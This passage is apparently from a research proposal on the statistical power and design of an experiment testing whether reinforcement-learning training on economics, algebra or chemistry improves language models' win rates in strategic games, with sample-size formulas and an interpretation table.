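$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.2499+0.2464)}{0.0049}\approx 795$$

matches. Zhou and colleagues played 100 per model, which by the same calculation gives about a 17% chance of detecting a true gain of 7 points. Fewer than 795 would be enough if some games were very easy and others very hard, as theirs were, but it would be risky to assume this for new games.

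This calculation compares two particular models. To compare economics with algebra, we also have to allow for differences between training runs on the same subject. If each subject has $R$ runs, each run plays $m$ matches, and the runs' true win rates have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the difference between two subjects is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\tau^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}.$$

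If $\tau$ is 3 percentage points, three runs per subject, the minimum that Tu and colleagues recommend, would be too few no matter how many matches each run includes. Eight runs per subject with 200 matches each give a standard error of 2.3 points. After allowing for the small number of runs, that is just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference. If $\tau$ is 5 points, the experiment needs about 14 runs per subject.

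With eight runs in each of the four groups, each trained model would play every game four times under each rulebook, using two deals, each played from both seats. That makes 400 matches per model and 12,800 in total, less than a third of the number in GENSTRAT. The starting model would also play these games to provide a baseline.

The researchers should report illegal moves, unreadable answers and replies cut off by a token limit separately from ordinary losses. Suppose a model wins 50 matches out of 100, loses 30 and forfeits 20 through illegal moves. If training eliminated the forfeits without improving the model's strategy, it would win about 62, a gain of 12 points. Repeating the matches with the legal moves listed in the prompt would show how much of any gain remains when illegal moves are no longer a problem.

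| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Economics beats algebra and chemistry under both rulebooks | The economics taught something about strategy |
| Economics does better only with economic language | The model responds to familiar vocabulary |
| All three subjects help equally | Practice at reasoning, or imitation of the teacher, matters more than the subject |
| Random rewards work as well as correct ones | GRPO strengthened what the model already favoured |
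| Only the number of forfeits falls | The model learned to follow the format |

The researchers should choose the main comparison before they see any results. The best choice is economics against algebra with the random names, since neither the vocabulary nor general practice at reasoning could easily explain a difference. If the two subjects scored equally, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +5 points, which would rule out an advantage for economics of 7 points or more.
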